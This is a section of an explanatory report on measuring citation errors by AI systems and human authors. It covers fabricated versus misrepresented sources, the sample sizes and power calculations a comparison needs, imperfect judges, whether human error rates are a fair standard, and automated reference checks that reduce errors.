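A combined error rate hides the difference between misrepresenting a source and inventing one. Suppose human authors misrepresent 13% of their sources and invent almost none, while a model misrepresents 10% and invents another 3%. Both have an error rate of about 13%, but about one in 33 of the model's references would be to a non-existent source, compared with one in several thousand of the human authors' references.

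Support scores can mislead in the same way when they leave out dead links. If 94% of the sources that open support their statements, but 10% of all links are made up, only about 85% of citations lead to a supporting source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* argues that support scores overestimate reliability for this reason. The problem affects any benchmark that scores only the sources it can open, but not one that counts a dead link as a failure.

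Separate baselines also require very different amounts of evidence. If a model cites 1,000 works that all exist, its true rate of non-existent references could still be as high as 0.3%, ten times the rate in Xu and colleagues' conference papers. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03% would take roughly 10,000 references, all of them real. Checking whether a work exists takes much less work than judging whether it supports the claim.

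### How many citations a comparison needs

For support, the necessary number depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose the true error rates are 12% for an AI system and 17% for human authors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of citations on each side must be

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

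With *p*₁ = 0.12 and *p*₂ = 0.17, the terms in square brackets add up to 0.2467, so

*n* = 7.85 × 0.2467 / 0.0025 ≈ 775

This assumes that the citations are independent, but citations in the same document tend to be right or wrong together. A careless author makes several mistakes, and an agent whose search went badly may misuse most of its sources. If the evaluator grades *m* citations per document and their correlation is ρ, the required number of citations is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The table shows the approximate number of citations needed on each side, with the number of documents in brackets.

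| Citations graded per document | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 775 (775) | 775 (775) |
| 5 | 1,085 (217) | 1,705 (341) |
| 10 | 1,470 (147) | 2,870 (287) |
| 34 | 3,330 (98) | 8,450 (248) |

It is better to grade a few citations from each of many documents when grading is the main expense, and more citations from each document when writing is, as it is with experts. With ten citations graded from each, the 250 expert answers that OpenScholar's developers collected would be enough if the correlation is 0.1, but slightly too few if it is 0.3.

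An imperfect judge increases the required sample sizes further. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the true rates of 12% and 17% appear as 18.4% and 21.9%. Detecting that smaller gap takes about 2,060 independent citations per side, before allowing for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy.

Giving people and AI systems the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed, because pairing removes the variation caused by some questions being harder for everyone. Chaganti compared versions of one small AI system this way on 63 tasks, calculating margins of error from whole tasks instead of single claims. One comparison had a margin of about five points either way. At that precision, detecting a five-point difference with 80% power would take about 130 tasks. Comparing people with AI systems could take more or fewer, since they may find different questions hard.

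Small studies are weak evidence that a system cites as well as people do. If each side has 200 independent citations and an error rate of 15%, the margin of error on the difference is seven percentage points. A study of that size could find no significant difference even if the system were several points worse.

### Should human authors be the standard?

A human baseline keeps evaluators from setting a standard that no author meets. Every AI system and every journal would fail a standard of zero errors, so it couldn't help anyone choose between them. The baseline also compensates for strict judging. A judge that wrongly flags one sound citation in ten will give a perfect system an error rate of 10%, which is not a poor result if the same judge gives careful human authors a similar rate.

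Critics can reply that an error does more harm when a machine repeats it. If several authors misread the nap trial independently, they will make different mistakes, and a reader who compares their papers may notice. A chatbot can give the same misreading to a million people who never see another version. The error rate per citation is the same in both cases, so comparing rates doesn't show the difference in harm.

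Human errors are also correlated, as the opioid letter shows, and the objection applies to some AI errors more than others. Xu and colleagues repeated their requests and found that about 51% of GPT-5's real references had titles that came up again, compared with 4% of its non-existent ones. Different users will therefore mostly receive different invented references. A misreading that the model learned from many papers is more likely to recur. The evaluator can check for this by asking the same question many times and reporting how often each error recurs.

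Scale also matters, because at the same error rate, a system that writes a thousand times as many citations as a person will make a thousand times as many errors. An individual reader is no worse off, since the proportion of correct citations is the same, but journals and database editors have to deal with the total, and some errors reach influential documents. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that fabricated references were 57% more common in review articles than in other papers, and clinical guidelines often rely on reviews.

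Another objection is that human authors are accountable for their work. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 91.5% of researchers held authors primarily responsible for checking references, and only 2.1% named the developers of AI tools. A researcher who publishes a chatbot's citation takes on that responsibility, but someone at home who asks a chatbot about naps has no author to hold responsible.

In practice, authors seldom face consequences for citation errors. Nearly all the papers in which Topaz and colleagues found non-existent references were still uncorrected at the time of the audit. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 76.7% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. These findings weaken the argument from responsibility but do not refute it, because a named author can still explain what they read and correct the paper. When no person is responsible for an answer, it is reasonable to ask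 for a lower error rate than that of human authors.

AI systems should be expected to make fewer errors than human authors, mainly because their errors can be much easier to prevent. Few authors have time to reread every source for every draft, but software can do so routinely. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the full text of its sources and told it to match its confidence to the evidence, the share of its conclusions that were too strong fell from 61% to 25%. For GPT Luna 5.6, it fell from 29% to 12%. Rao and Callison-Burch had their models revise each reference against the publisher's record, which raised the share of fully correct references from 51% to 78%.

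Shin and colleagues' automated check caught 60 of 62 problematic references in a test set and wrongly flagged about 3 of the 208 sound ones. Correcting every reference it flagged would reduce GPT-5.5's rate of problematic references from 11.5% to about 0.4%. If a developer could add such a check but doesn't, the fact that people make the same errors is a weak excuse for the ones that remain.
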